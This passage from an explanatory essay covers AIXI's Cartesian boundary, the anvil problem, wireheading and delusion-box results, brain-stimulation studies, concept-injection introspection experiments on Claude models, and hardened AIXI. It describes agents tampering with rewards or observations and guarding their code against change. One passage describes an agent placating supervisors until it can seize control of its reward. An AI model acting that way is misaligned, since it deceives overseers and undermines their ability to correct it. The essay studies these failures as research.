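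Xia points out that a predictor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 may well expect 2 and then endless zeros, even though it has not yet seen a zero. Rob concedes this, but doubts that a robot's experiences before it jumps off a cliff would form such a neat series. He compares predicting death to predicting that the next item in a list of numbers will be PINEAPPLE. He also asks how likely you would think it, after several strange accidents with a toaster, that making toast will end the universe. He presents the toaster example as an aid to intuition, and the PINEAPPLE comparison is also only that. The argument about program length is better, but it assumes that predicting an end always takes an extra rule.

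That assumption may be false. One of AIXI's hypotheses simulates the physics of the laboratory and prints whatever number is in the robot's reward circuit. If an anvil crushes the circuit in the simulation, the program might keep printing zeros without any extra rule. AIXI would then wrongly expect to keep choosing actions after the blow, but it would expect no reward for them, which is enough to make it avoid the anvil. Whether such a program would be among the shortest depends on details the dialogue doesn't settle.

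A tiny probability of death can also affect behaviour. If AIXI expects to gain nothing by dropping the anvil, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing all its future rewards is a reason not to, but the same chance may not stop it if it expects to learn something useful. The dialogue therefore gives good reasons to doubt that AIXI would protect itself, but doesn't prove that it would drop the anvil.

Finally, Xia suggests that AIXI could defer to a better thinker. Rob's physical world-view is computable, so one of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that reasons as Rob does. If that program predicts better than the others, AIXI will come to rely on it. Rob answers that the program would first have to predict percepts better than all the others, and that there will always be simpler programs that match it on the past but differ on death or radical change. He doesn't prove that those programs are simpler,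 but no later percept can show which program was right about death, so AIXI would have to rely on the weights it started with.

### Hutter's defence, and pain

Hutter doesn't accept that AIXI would drop the anvil. According to Wyeth, he has always insisted that believing in a separate mind isn't a great handicap, because people historically believed in souls and mostly managed fine.

Critics reply that people also feel pain, which makes them protect their bodies whatever they believe about their souls. Some people who can't feel pain poke themselves in the eye or jump off roofs to impress their friends, and others walk on an injured foot until it becomes infected and has to be amputated. So the survival of human dualists doesn't show that an agent without pain would survive.

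The same cases also suggest that correct beliefs alone aren't enough. Someone who can't feel pain may know that bodies break and brains die, and still get hurt. Wyeth replies that engineers could give AIXI an equivalent of pain by lowering its reward when its sensors detect damage. AIXI would not need to know what its body is, because it could learn to avoid the signal before learning what the signal means. This is Xia's first proposal again and has the same limits. It helps only with dangers that trigger the signal before they destroy AIXI, and only if AIXI can't switch the signal off.

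The comparison with human dualists is also imperfect, because few of them were as strict as AIXI. People who believed in souls still knew that wine and fever change how a person thinks, so they could take precautions against both.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI doesn't need a special symbol to represent death. Some of its programs print percepts for a while and then print nothing more, and no general method can identify them all in advance. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If $h$ is the history so far, $a_t$ the next action and $\nu$ an environment, the probability of death at that step is

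$$L_\nu(h a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h a_t)$$

For example, if the environment can produce only two percepts, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the probability of death is 0.1.

An agent that receives no percept also receives no reward. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent therefore values every policy as if death led to a state where the reward is always 0. As a result, adding a constant to every reward can change what the agent does, although it normally makes no difference. Suppose an agent receives 0.3 in each cycle while it is alive, so it prefers life to death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, it receives −0.7 in each cycle while death still counts as 0, so it now prefers death.

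Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that already knows its true environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, provided that rewards are never negative and some action has positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Xia's punishments therefore carry a risk, since an agent that expects more punishment than reward will prefer to die. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

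AIXI doesn't know its true environment, and surviving leads it to underestimate the risk of death. Suppose every cycle carries a 10% risk of death. AIXI compares this true hypothesis with a safe one that makes the same predictions about percepts but leaves out the risk. Each time AIXI survives, it receives a percept that had probability 1 under the safe hypothesis but only 0.9 under the true one. After 50 cycles, the odds have shifted towards the safe hypothesis by a factor of $1/0.9^{50}$, or about 200, although the next cycle is just as dangerous. Only AIXI's death could be evidence for the true hypothesis, and AIXI can't learn from that. In the long run, its estimate of the risk tends to zero for the actions it takes.

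An agent's estimate of its chance of dying can stay high for actions it hasn't tried. Martin and colleagues describe a world where an agent can either take a safe action or jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is safe and may keep believing that a jump would kill it. But an agent that keeps taking risks and surviving becomes convinced that it is immortal.

This result weakens Rob's claim that death is not among AIXI's hypotheses. Those hypotheses include the end of its percepts, which has the same value as death for an agent that only wants reward. But the result doesn't show that AIXI will give the end of its percepts a high probability when it sees an anvil falling. That still depends on the weights of its programs. The result also doesn't apply to damage that leaves the agent running. In the levers example, no probability is missing, because the percepts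 continue after the current has rewritten the program.

### When thinking has physical effects

A real computer heats up as it computes, but an agent that believes in a Cartesian boundary assumes it can think for as long as it likes without affecting anything. In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can crack the box open and take them all. Cracking the box requires solving a very hard calculation, but the box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

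Suppose one agent works out how to crack the box while another has the answer stored in memory. Both output the same action, but the first overheats and gets nothing, and the second gets ten prizes. An environment in Hutter's model receives only the actions, so it would have to give both agents the same reward. It therefore can't represent the game. Soares concludes that the game also lies outside the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, which scores an agent $A$ by its total reward $R_M(A)$ in every computable environment $M$, with more weight for simpler ones:

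$$LH(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M \rangle}\, R_M(A)$$

Here $\langle M \rangle$ is the length of the environment's program in bits.

Wyeth objects that an agent could learn the correlation between trying to crack the box and losing the prizes, and after a few losses would settle for taking one prize. This works if the agent's temperature depends on which action it chooses. But AIXI's computable version makes the same enormous search in every cycle, whatever it does, so it would overheat even while deciding to take a single prize. It could learn that the box always destroys the prizes, but it has no action that makes it think less. If engineers added one, the heat would become an effect of the agent's output, and the two-machine model could represent the game. So an agent that scores high on Legg and Hutter's measure might do well in the Heating Up game, but its score is not evidence that it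 would.

### The delusion box

The boundary also affects which goals an agent can have. AIXI receives only percepts, so its goal has to be about percepts. An agent with such a goal may prefer to change its percepts rather than the world they are supposed to represent.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a "delusion box", a device that every observation passes through before reaching the agent. Each action has two parts: an ordinary action in the world beyond the box, and a program that sets how the box alters the observations. At first the box leaves them unchanged. The box is part of the environment, so an agent that uses it doesn't breach the Cartesian boundary.

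Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ mainly in what they value.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its percepts | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a predictable series |
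| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids using it constantly |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability that it does, $\bar r$ the average reward the agent could earn honestly if it does, and 1 the maximum reward. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

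$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For an honest average of 0.5, this is a probability of two thirds. A much lower probability can be enough for the goal-seeking agent. Each step of delay halves the value of its goal, so if reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and the box can fake it in one, the agent needs a probability of only about 0.2%.

The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because it already knows what its own program will make the box print. Such observations can't rule out any hypothesis about the world beyond the box, where there is most to learn. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. That seems too quick to me because, although the agent behaves as its designers intended, nothing in its goal stops it from doing harm in order to learn.

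Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, and let the agents consider this possibility when they plan. In a simple case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. It can get the maximum reward from the box in every cycle as long as it remains itself, so the only thing left to worry about is losing its code. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it must replace its observations to make them predictable and can then no longer see threats coming. (Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and several hold only for special cases or for agents that already know their environment.)

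The anvil problem and the delusion box are separate problems. An agent that knows the world can rewrite its program will guard that program, but it may still feed itself false rewards.

### Why such an agent has no reason to prefer true percepts

Whether a percept is true depends on the world as well as the percept, but the agent's goal assigns value only to histories of percepts and actions. Two plans that lead to the same histories with the same probabilities therefore have the same value, even if one cleans a room and the other deceives the camera. If deceiving the camera gives a slightly higher reward, the agent will prefer that plan. The designer would consider this a mistake, but the agent is choosing the plan that its goal values more.

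True percepts can still be useful to an agent that fakes its reward. In Ring and Orseau's model, the reinforcement-learning agent can fake the reward and leave its other observations accurate, which helps it notice threats.

Soares describes an agent that earns reward when its video input shows smiling faces, so it puts a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. Supervision may only delay this kind of tampering. If people punish the agent when they catch it tampering, and it works out that they control its reward, it has a reason to keep them happy until it can take control of the reward itself.

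Researchers call this sort of behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which scientists stimulated "reward" directly through electrodes in rats' brains. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) classify the ways it can happen in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. They start with AIXI and, one by one, move its parts into the environment, where the agent's actions can affect them. An agent is "partially embedded" if its actions can directly affect some of these parts as well as the state of the world. For each part it can affect, the agent can tamper with either the current signal or the function that produces that signal.

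| Part | Tampering with the signal | Tampering with the function |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Overwrite the reward with the maximum | Make every state of the world earn the maximum |
| Observation | Replace what the sensors report | Change how the sensors turn the world into observations |
| Belief | Edit the stored belief | Make every observation support the most rewarding belief |

An agent has a reason to tamper only with parts that affect its reward. If the reward depended directly on the state of the world, faking observations would not increase it. But a real device has to calculate the reward from something it observes, so faking observations can increase the reward.

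Majha and colleagues demonstrated the four kinds of tampering with rewards and observations in simulations. Their agent, an approximation of AIXI, moves around a grid between 7 and 20 squares wide and looks for squares that dispense reward. One blue square tampers with the agent when the agent steps on it. In one version, it replaces every later reward with a number of about $10^{16}$. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the blue square, while those with less computing power sometimes missed it. The programmers supplied the blue square and told the agent the layout of the grid, so the experiment shows that such agents will take an opportunity to tamper, but not that they would discover one.

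As a remedy, Bill Hibbard proposes defining the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. A cleaning robot with such a goal gains nothing by closing its eyes, because it still believes the room is dirty. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model for this to work. But he adds that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, it may shoot itself while drying its hair because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

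The robot also has to store its beliefs somewhere, and may be able to edit them. Majha and colleagues consider it unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule would have any reason to edit them. I think that depends on how the agent evaluates the edit. If it uses its present beliefs to predict the state of the room, it will predict that editing leaves the room dirty and won't edit, but it will edit if it predicts its future reward and that reward will be calculated from the edited belief.

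## Can an agent notice an input that did not come through its senses?

An agent that doubts its boundary still has to detect when something crosses it. An influence on its internal state may carry no sign that it came from outside, because an altered number in memory looks like any other number. The influence may also alter the part of the agent that would detect it, as a drug can impair the judgment a person needs to realise they are drugged.

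Suppose someone slips a drug into your drink. You may notice that you feel different from a moment ago. You may identify the change as, say, a feeling of dread. And you may attribute it to an outside cause rather than to worry about tomorrow's exam. You can do some of these without the others. Astronauts who see flashes in a dark cabin notice a change and identify it as light, but they need physics to attribute it to particles. A friend who saw someone drug your drink could also tell you before you felt anything, but that information would reach you through your ears.

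We can define noticing for a machine without settling whether it is conscious. A machine notices a type of change if it reports the change more often when it has happened than when it hasn't. An experiment therefore has to measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. A device that always reports interference doesn't notice it by this definition, because its false alarm rate is as high as its detection rate.

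### Movements that patients disowned

In the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield began to operate on people whose epilepsy did not respond to standard drugs. He used only a local anaesthetic, so his patients could tell him what they felt as he touched an electrode to the surface of their brains. While looking for the spots where a current brought on the sensations that usually preceded a seizure, he also stimulated many healthy areas. According to *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain*, a textbook chapter, a current in the motor strip, which controls the muscles, moved parts of the opposite side of the body. The movements surprised the patients, who had not made them voluntarily.

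The current had bypassed every sense organ, yet the patients knew that the movements were not theirs. They could tell without any access to the current, because they felt a limb move that they had not intended to move. They also knew that a surgeon was working on their brain, so they had an outside cause to attribute the movements to.

Another patient heard a Beethoven symphony so lifelike that the patient accused Penfield of secretly turning on a radio. The patient noticed a change, identified its content in detail and correctly blamed Penfield, but wrongly believed the music had come in through the ears. At other spots, the current made patients suddenly feel fear, euphoria or a sense that everything was familiar. These feelings changed how their situation seemed to them without adding a sight or sound.

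By 1975, Penfield had come to believe that mind and brain were two separate elements. One reason was that no electrode had ever made a patient will or believe something. If he was right, a surgeon could affect a person's muscles and senses but not their will, so there would be something like a Cartesian boundary inside the skull.

### Intentions that came from an electrode

Later surgeons did produce something close to willing. In *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991) placed grids of electrodes between the two halves of the brain in 13 patients. A weak current in the supplementary motor cortex, which lies in front of the motor strip, sometimes gave a patient an urge to move a limb, and a stronger one could make the limb move. Accounts differ on how this felt. Discover's *electrical stimulation produces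 feelings of free will* describes the urges as irrepressible and seemingly beyond the patients' will, while the review *From Freedom From to Freedom To* reports that patients identified the resulting movements as their own.

Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake for surgery. Some received a current in the inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. Stimulating the right side gave them a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot, and stimulating the left side made them want to move their lips and talk. None of them moved. When the surgeons increased the current, the patients believed they had moved, and one said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" Electrodes detected no muscle activity.

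Stimulating the premotor cortex, which is further forward in the brain, had the opposite effect. The patients' mouths and limbs moved, but they firmly denied moving. One patient flexed his wrist, fingers and elbow without realising it, according to Discover.

The 2020 study *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* tested whether patients could notice an interruption to their own movement. Patients performed a task with the right hand, saying "OK" if the hand was still moving correctly and "stop" if it wasn't. In four patients, a current in the premotor cortex halted the hand completely, but they still said "OK" in eight of nine trials. In another four, a current in the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals of touch and position from the body, also halted the hand, but these patients said "stop" every time. The table compares these results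 with the earlier ones.

| Area stimulated | What the body did | What patients reported |
|---|---|---|
| Motor strip | Moved | An involuntary movement |
| Supplementary motor area, weak current | Stayed still | An urge to move |
| Inferior parietal cortex, weak current | Stayed still | Wanting to move |
| Inferior parietal cortex, stronger current | Stayed still | Having moved |
| Premotor cortex, at rest | Moved | Not having moved |
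| Premotor cortex, during a hand task | Hand stopped | Still doing the task |
| Somatosensory cortex, during a hand task | Hand stopped | Hand had stopped |

The current stopped hand movement in both groups, but only the people stimulated in the premotor cortex did not notice that their hand had stopped. The simplest explanation is that the premotor cortex helps to monitor movement as well as produce it, so the current disabled both functions.

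The parietal results suggest that people recognise their own movements partly by the intention that precedes them. Discover reports that Angela Sirigu, one of Desmurget's co-authors, holds that the brain's intention and its prediction of what will follow together create the experience of having moved. Penfield's patients could disown their movements because the intention was missing. If an electrode supplies the intention, patients can no longer use its absence to tell that a movement wasn't theirs.

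Scientific American's *The Will to Power* adds that the patients described these desires without prompting and reported none when the surgeons only pretended to stimulate them. So the patients noticed a change and could name the body part involved, but the desire felt like their own. A patient can feel a desire from within and still work out that the surgeon produced it, so this feeling doesn't show that they were deceived about its cause.

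*Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* counts only four patients with parietal stimulation, one of whom had a tumour near the stimulated spot that might have reorganised the surrounding cortex. The same study applied magnetic pulses to the parietal cortex through the scalp and produced no sensation of movement, though mostly at a different location from the patients' stimulation and for half a second at a time instead of four seconds. *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* suggests that the stronger parietal current probably also activated connected areas, in which case the parietal cortex does not produce the illusion of having moved on its own.

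The results also don't quite refute Penfield. The parietal patients wanted to move but lay still, and wanting to move is different from deciding to. But the results do show that an electric current can reach a part of the mind much closer to the will than Penfield had managed to.

### Writing a concept into a language model

Researchers can choose exactly what to write into a language model and can run the same model repeatedly from the same starting point, neither of which a surgeon can do with a brain. The model reads text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. Each layer adds something to the list, and the last one gives probabilities for the next token. Text is the model's designed input, but someone with access to the computer running the model can also change the activations directly, partway through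 the calculation.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used this side channel to test whether the models could notice such a change. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, began by asking a model to talk about a word such as "bread" and recording its activations $a_w$ just before it answered. He then subtracted the average $\bar a$ of its activations for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations $h$ in a later conversation:

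$$v_w = a_w - \bar a, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The list $v_w$ works as a representation of the word, since injecting it with a large enough $\alpha$ makes the model talk about that word.

In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued through the answer. The model had to say that it detected something before it named the concept. Otherwise it might have noticed that it was writing about bread and inferred the injection from its own words, as an outsider could. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers.

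Lindsey tested 50 words on nine Claude models, from the Claude 3 family to Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, detecting and correctly naming the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the nine models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. The actual false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%, but even then a detection by Opus 4.1 would be good evidence that something happened. A failure to report an injection is much weaker evidence that there wasn't one. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model detects 20% of them, the lack of a report lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%.

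The 20% figure also comes from favourable conditions. For Opus 4.1, success peaked at one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. At high strengths, the answers became incoherent. When Lindsey injected the concept into later layers, the model sometimes mentioned it without recognising that anything was wrong. Abstract words such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best.

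A warning made a large difference. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, an injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. Real interference usually comes without a warning, so this result may be a better guide to what happens in practice than the 20% detection rate in trials with a warning.

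### Detection without access to the content

After the model claims to detect something, it often names the right word, which isn't surprising because the injection pushes it towards that word anyway. Lindsey therefore considers the detection itself more interesting, since the representation of bread has no obvious connection with the idea of tampering. He suggests that the model may have a mechanism that responds when activations differ from what would be expected in the context. Such a mechanism must have developed for another purpose, since the models never encountered injections in training.

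Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment on large open-source models from the Qwen and Llama families. These models could also detect an injection but often could not identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Wrong guesses came early, but the models needed more tokens to name the right word than to detect the injection. If they read the content first and inferred from it that something was wrong, we would expect the content to be available at least as early as the detection. In Lindsey's trials with no injection, "apple" was also one of the two words named most often by a variant of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. Models may produce this word by default when a question requires an answer.

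The detection might not concern the model's own state. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Lederman and Mahowald also examined whether an altered model reports an anomaly because the text it is reading now looks unusual. If "bread" is added to a model's activations, an ordinary question about injected thoughts may seem like unlikely text. The model would then be detecting a mismatch between itself and its input without registering which had changed, much as a person with a fever who feels cold may not know whether the room is cold.

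*Introspection or entropy?* raises the possibility that the results reflect only uncertainty, not introspection. An injection might make the model less sure of its answer, and since its usual answer is "no", it would then say "yes" more often. Lindsey had tested this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But this control works only if the model was about as sure of "no" on the unrelated questions as on the question about injected thoughts. Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 25, whatever the question. If the odds for the question about injected thoughts were 1 to 100, they become 1 to 4, and the model says "yes" in 20% of trials. If the odds for an unrelated question were 1 to a million, "yes" remains far too rare to observe.

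Another of Lindsey's results counts against the simplest version of this explanation. He injected random lists of numbers with the same overall size as a concept at strength 8, four times the strength in his main test. Opus 4.1 reported these in only 9 of 100 trials. So the effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, though a meaningful change might still disturb the model's confidence more than a random one.

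Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant character that developers train it to play. Lindsey had likewise found that Claude models without this later training reported injections about as often when there were none. Training can also improve detection directly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa gave models a small amount of extra training and reached up to 95.5% detection, with no false alarms, on concepts left out of the training, and that the models named 71.2% of these concepts. This makes the low rates in models without the extra training look less like a fixed limit. But the extra training in effect gives a model a designed sensor for injected concepts, so its score is no evidence that it would notice other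 kinds of interference, such as a change to its permanent parameters.

In all these experiments, the injection might disturb the model's report as well as the state it reports on. *Latent Introspection* (2026) separates the two by stopping the injection before the model starts to answer, so that the altered activations remain only in the model's stored record of the conversation. It concludes that models can detect these earlier injections, based mainly on tests of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with limited replications on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. An agent is in an easier position here than the patients whose premotor cortex received a current, because only its memory is altered and not the process that examines it.

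### Outputs that the model wrongly accepted as its own

A model that reports an "injected thought" has not worked out that the cause was external, because the question already contained that explanation. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing attribution. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the answer himself in the model's place, such as "bread" after an unrelated sentence. When he asked whether the model had meant to say this, it usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

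Lindsey then injected the representation of "bread" into the model's activations from before the answer. The model more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and it invented a reason why the word had come to mind. Injecting the same representation after the answer had no such effect. The model was apparently checking the word against a record of what it had been about to say, which the injection had altered. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, which were also the best at detecting injections in the main test. It peaked slightly over halfway through the model's layers, at a different layer from the one where detection peaked.

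Penfield's patients disowned a movement because no intention had preceded it, just as the model disowned "bread". In Desmurget's experiment, the current produced an intention, which the patients felt was their own. Both the patients and the model decide whether an output is their own by checking an internal record, so anyone who can write to that record can change the answer. This comparison is about how the check works and doesn't require the model to have experiences.

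### A limit for every agent

These experiments don't show how often agents in general would detect inputs that bypass their senses. The patients had epilepsy or brain tumours, and could report what they felt. The language models learned from text in which people describe their own minds, and Lindsey tested only models older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent with a different design might detect everything these systems miss, or, like AIXI, might be unable even to consider that someone has altered its history.

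A simple calculation does apply to every agent. Let $s$ be the state of everything inside the agent that determines its answer, including the part that looks for interference. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of that state after interference, $q(s)$ its probability without interference, and $r(s)$ the probability that an agent in that state reports interference. The detection rate $D$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ then satisfy

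$$D - F = \sum_s r(s)\,\big(p(s) - q(s)\big) \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |p(s) - q(s)|$$

The right-hand side is 0 if interference puts the agent in the same states, with the same probabilities, as ordinary life does, and 1 if interference always puts it in a state that never arises otherwise. An agent can therefore detect interference from the inside only to the extent that the interference leads to states that are unusual for that agent.

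An agent cannot detect a change to the single memory bit that the environment sometimes overwrites if the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 with or without interference. If the agent keeps three copies, as it would for a majority vote, it can also check whether they disagree. Each copy changes independently in 5% of steps, so all three change together in only about one step in 8,000, and the agent would notice almost every step in which any copy changed. But it would miss the change if someone wrote the same wrong value into all three copies, or if the interference reached the comparison and fixed its result at "agree".

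The experiments fit this pattern. A healthy person's arm rarely rises without intention, so people disown the movement at once. A wish to lick one's lips is common, so nothing about it suggests that a surgeon caused it. The concept of bread is out of place in a conversation about something else, but it fits just before the model appears to have said "bread". An agent can make more states look unusual by keeping more records to compare. For instance, it can recompute its past choices and check them against what it did. It would still miss a change that altered all the records consistently.

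## Can an agent that assumes the boundary still learn to guard against interference?

An agent can detect some interference by recomputing its past choices and comparing them with what it did. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a variant of AIXI that recomputes its choices at every step. Wyeth devised it with Hutter and calls it hardened AIXI, after the radiation hardening that protects electronics. Hardened AIXI keeps the Cartesian boundary and all of AIXI's hypotheses, and changes only how the agent interprets its own past.

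The idea came out of their disagreement about whether AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head. When electrodes in people's brains change their behaviour, we conclude that thinking is physical. The two men argued about whether AIXI could reach the same conclusion by experimenting on its own hardware. They eventually realised they had made different assumptions about a case that AIXI's definition leaves open, in which the history contains an action AIXI would never have chosen.

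### A friend at the controls

AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward. If nothing interferes with AIXI, it never meets a history containing an action it wouldn't take, so what it would do after such a history doesn't affect its expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter therefore note in a footnote that an optimal policy need not follow the usual formula after such a history.

The obvious way to fill the gap is to use the formula anyway. This version of the agent, ordinary AIXI, accepts the history as it stands and picks the best next action. Wyeth compares it to someone who watches a friend play a video game badly and is then handed the controller. The watcher has seen every button press and knows what each one did, but the friend's blunders are no evidence of how the watcher will play. If an electrode made ordinary AIXI choose badly for an hour, the agent would afterwards treat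 its actions from that hour the same way, as no evidence of how it will act from then on.

This is because AIXI's hypotheses predict only percepts. As Wyeth points out, AIXI plans its own actions instead of predicting them.

### The radiation robot

Wyeth credits Samuel Alexander with an example of the resulting mistake. A robot cleans up a nuclear disaster, where some rooms have enough radiation to flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

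For example, suppose that in room A the right action earns 10 and the wrong one loses 20, and that radiation changes the right action to the wrong one 30% of the time. Room B always earns 6. The robot spends 100 training shifts in each room and always chooses the right action in A. Its log records the actions it performed in A, which were 70 right actions that earned 10 each and 30 wrong ones that lost 20 each.

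Ordinary AIXI correctly learns from this log that the right action in A always earns 10. Since it plans to take the right action, it values a shift in A at 10 and prefers A to B. Another hundred shifts in A would earn about 700 and lose about 600. The new losses wouldn't change this preference, because each would appear in the log next to a wrong action, which AIXI doesn't intend to repeat.

Hardened AIXI ignores the actions in the log. It works out what it would have chosen in each of the 100 shifts, and the answer is always the right action. So its evidence is that choosing right in A earned 10 on 70 occasions and cost 20 on the other 30. A shift in A is therefore worth

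$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$$

and it goes to B.

| | Ordinary AIXI | Hardened AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Its choice in the 30 bad shifts, as it sees it | Wrong | Right |
| Value it puts on a shift in A | 10 | 1 |
| Room it prefers | A | B |
| What it then earns per shift, on average | 1 | 6 |

If the swap rate is $p$, a shift in A is worth $10 - 30p$, so hardened AIXI prefers B whenever it estimates $p$ at more than about 13%, even if it knows nothing about radiation.

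### Recomputing the past

To define hardened AIXI exactly, let $\pi$ be ordinary AIXI's policy, with some fixed rule for breaking ties so that it always gives a single answer. Given the percepts $e_1, e_2, \dots$, the recomputed actions are

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

The agent first computes $a^*_1$, which needs no history. It then uses $a^*_1$ and the first percept to compute $a^*_2$, and so on up to the present. Hardened AIXI's policy, $\pi_H$, outputs the last action in this sequence, regardless of the actions the agent actually performed. An approximation takes about $t$ times as long to recompute $t$ actions as to choose one, but the recomputation doesn't make the problem any more uncomputable than it already was.

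The agent still needs evidence that it did the wrong thing. In the radiation example, that evidence is the loss of 20. In other cases, its camera might show its arm moving the wrong way. Either way, the mismatch appears in the percepts, which AIXI's hypotheses have to explain. A program that predicts "choosing right in room A is sometimes followed by the sight of the arm doing wrong" is an ordinary hypothesis about the world, so hardened AIXI can learn about interference with itself without any hypothesis about itself.

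Wyeth suspects that people are closer to hardened AIXI than to ordinary AIXI, though he calls his argument far from rigorous. We perceive our own actions, as when we hear the words we say or see our hands move, but it is less clear that we keep a separate record of the decisions behind them. We may reconstruct those decisions when we look back. Penfield's patients similarly compared a movement they felt with what they had meant to do. But a surgeon could give a person a false intention, whereas hardened AIXI stores no intentions that anyone could edit.

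### Which action goes in the log

An agent could avoid the robot's mistake more easily if it recorded each action when it chose it, before anything could alter it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show how much this matters for learning programs that people use. One is Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. It adds the reward it just received to the value of the best action in the next situation, and so assumes, as AIXI does, that it will be able to take that action.

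Langlois and Everitt prove that if Q-learning records the actions actually performed, and keeps trying every action in every situation, it learns the policy that would be best if nothing altered its actions. They tested this on a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal and can drink whisky on the way. The whisky gives a small reward, but afterwards the agent often moves at random. Q-learning learned to drink it, while a method that scores whole policies by the reward they earn, without tracking which action caused what, learned to avoid it. They say Q-learning would also avoid the whisky if it recorded the actions it chose, before any alteration, because the random moves would then count as part of the environment.

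So computable agents can have this fault too. A simple remedy works when the interference comes after the choice, as with a jammed motor, but fails when the interference alters the choice itself. If a particle flips a bit while the processor is comparing two actions, the wrong action is logged as the agent's choice. Hardened AIXI handles both cases because it works out what its policy prescribes instead of looking up what the processor produced.

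### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth proves a theorem that makes this precise. Its main ingredient is a corruption function,

$$f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t},\, a_t,\, e_{<t})$$

which gives the probability that the agent performs action $a'_t$ when its policy has chosen $a_t$. The probability can depend on the actions performed and the percepts received before step $t$, written $a'_{<t}$ and $e_{<t}$. In room A, $f$ gives "wrong" a probability of 0.3 when the policy chooses "right". In room B the agent performs whatever it chooses.

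Someone who watches the agent from outside sees a corrupted policy, $f \circ \pi$. To get the probability of a performed action, we add up all the choices that could have led to it:

$$(f \circ \pi)(a'_t \mid a'_{<t},\, e_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t},\, a_t,\, e_{<t})\;\pi(a_t \mid a'_{<t},\, e_{<t})$$

We can also leave the policy alone and count the corruption as part of the world. If $\mu$ is the real environment, the extended environment $\mu_f$ takes the chosen actions as its input, corrupts them, and then responds as $\mu$ would:

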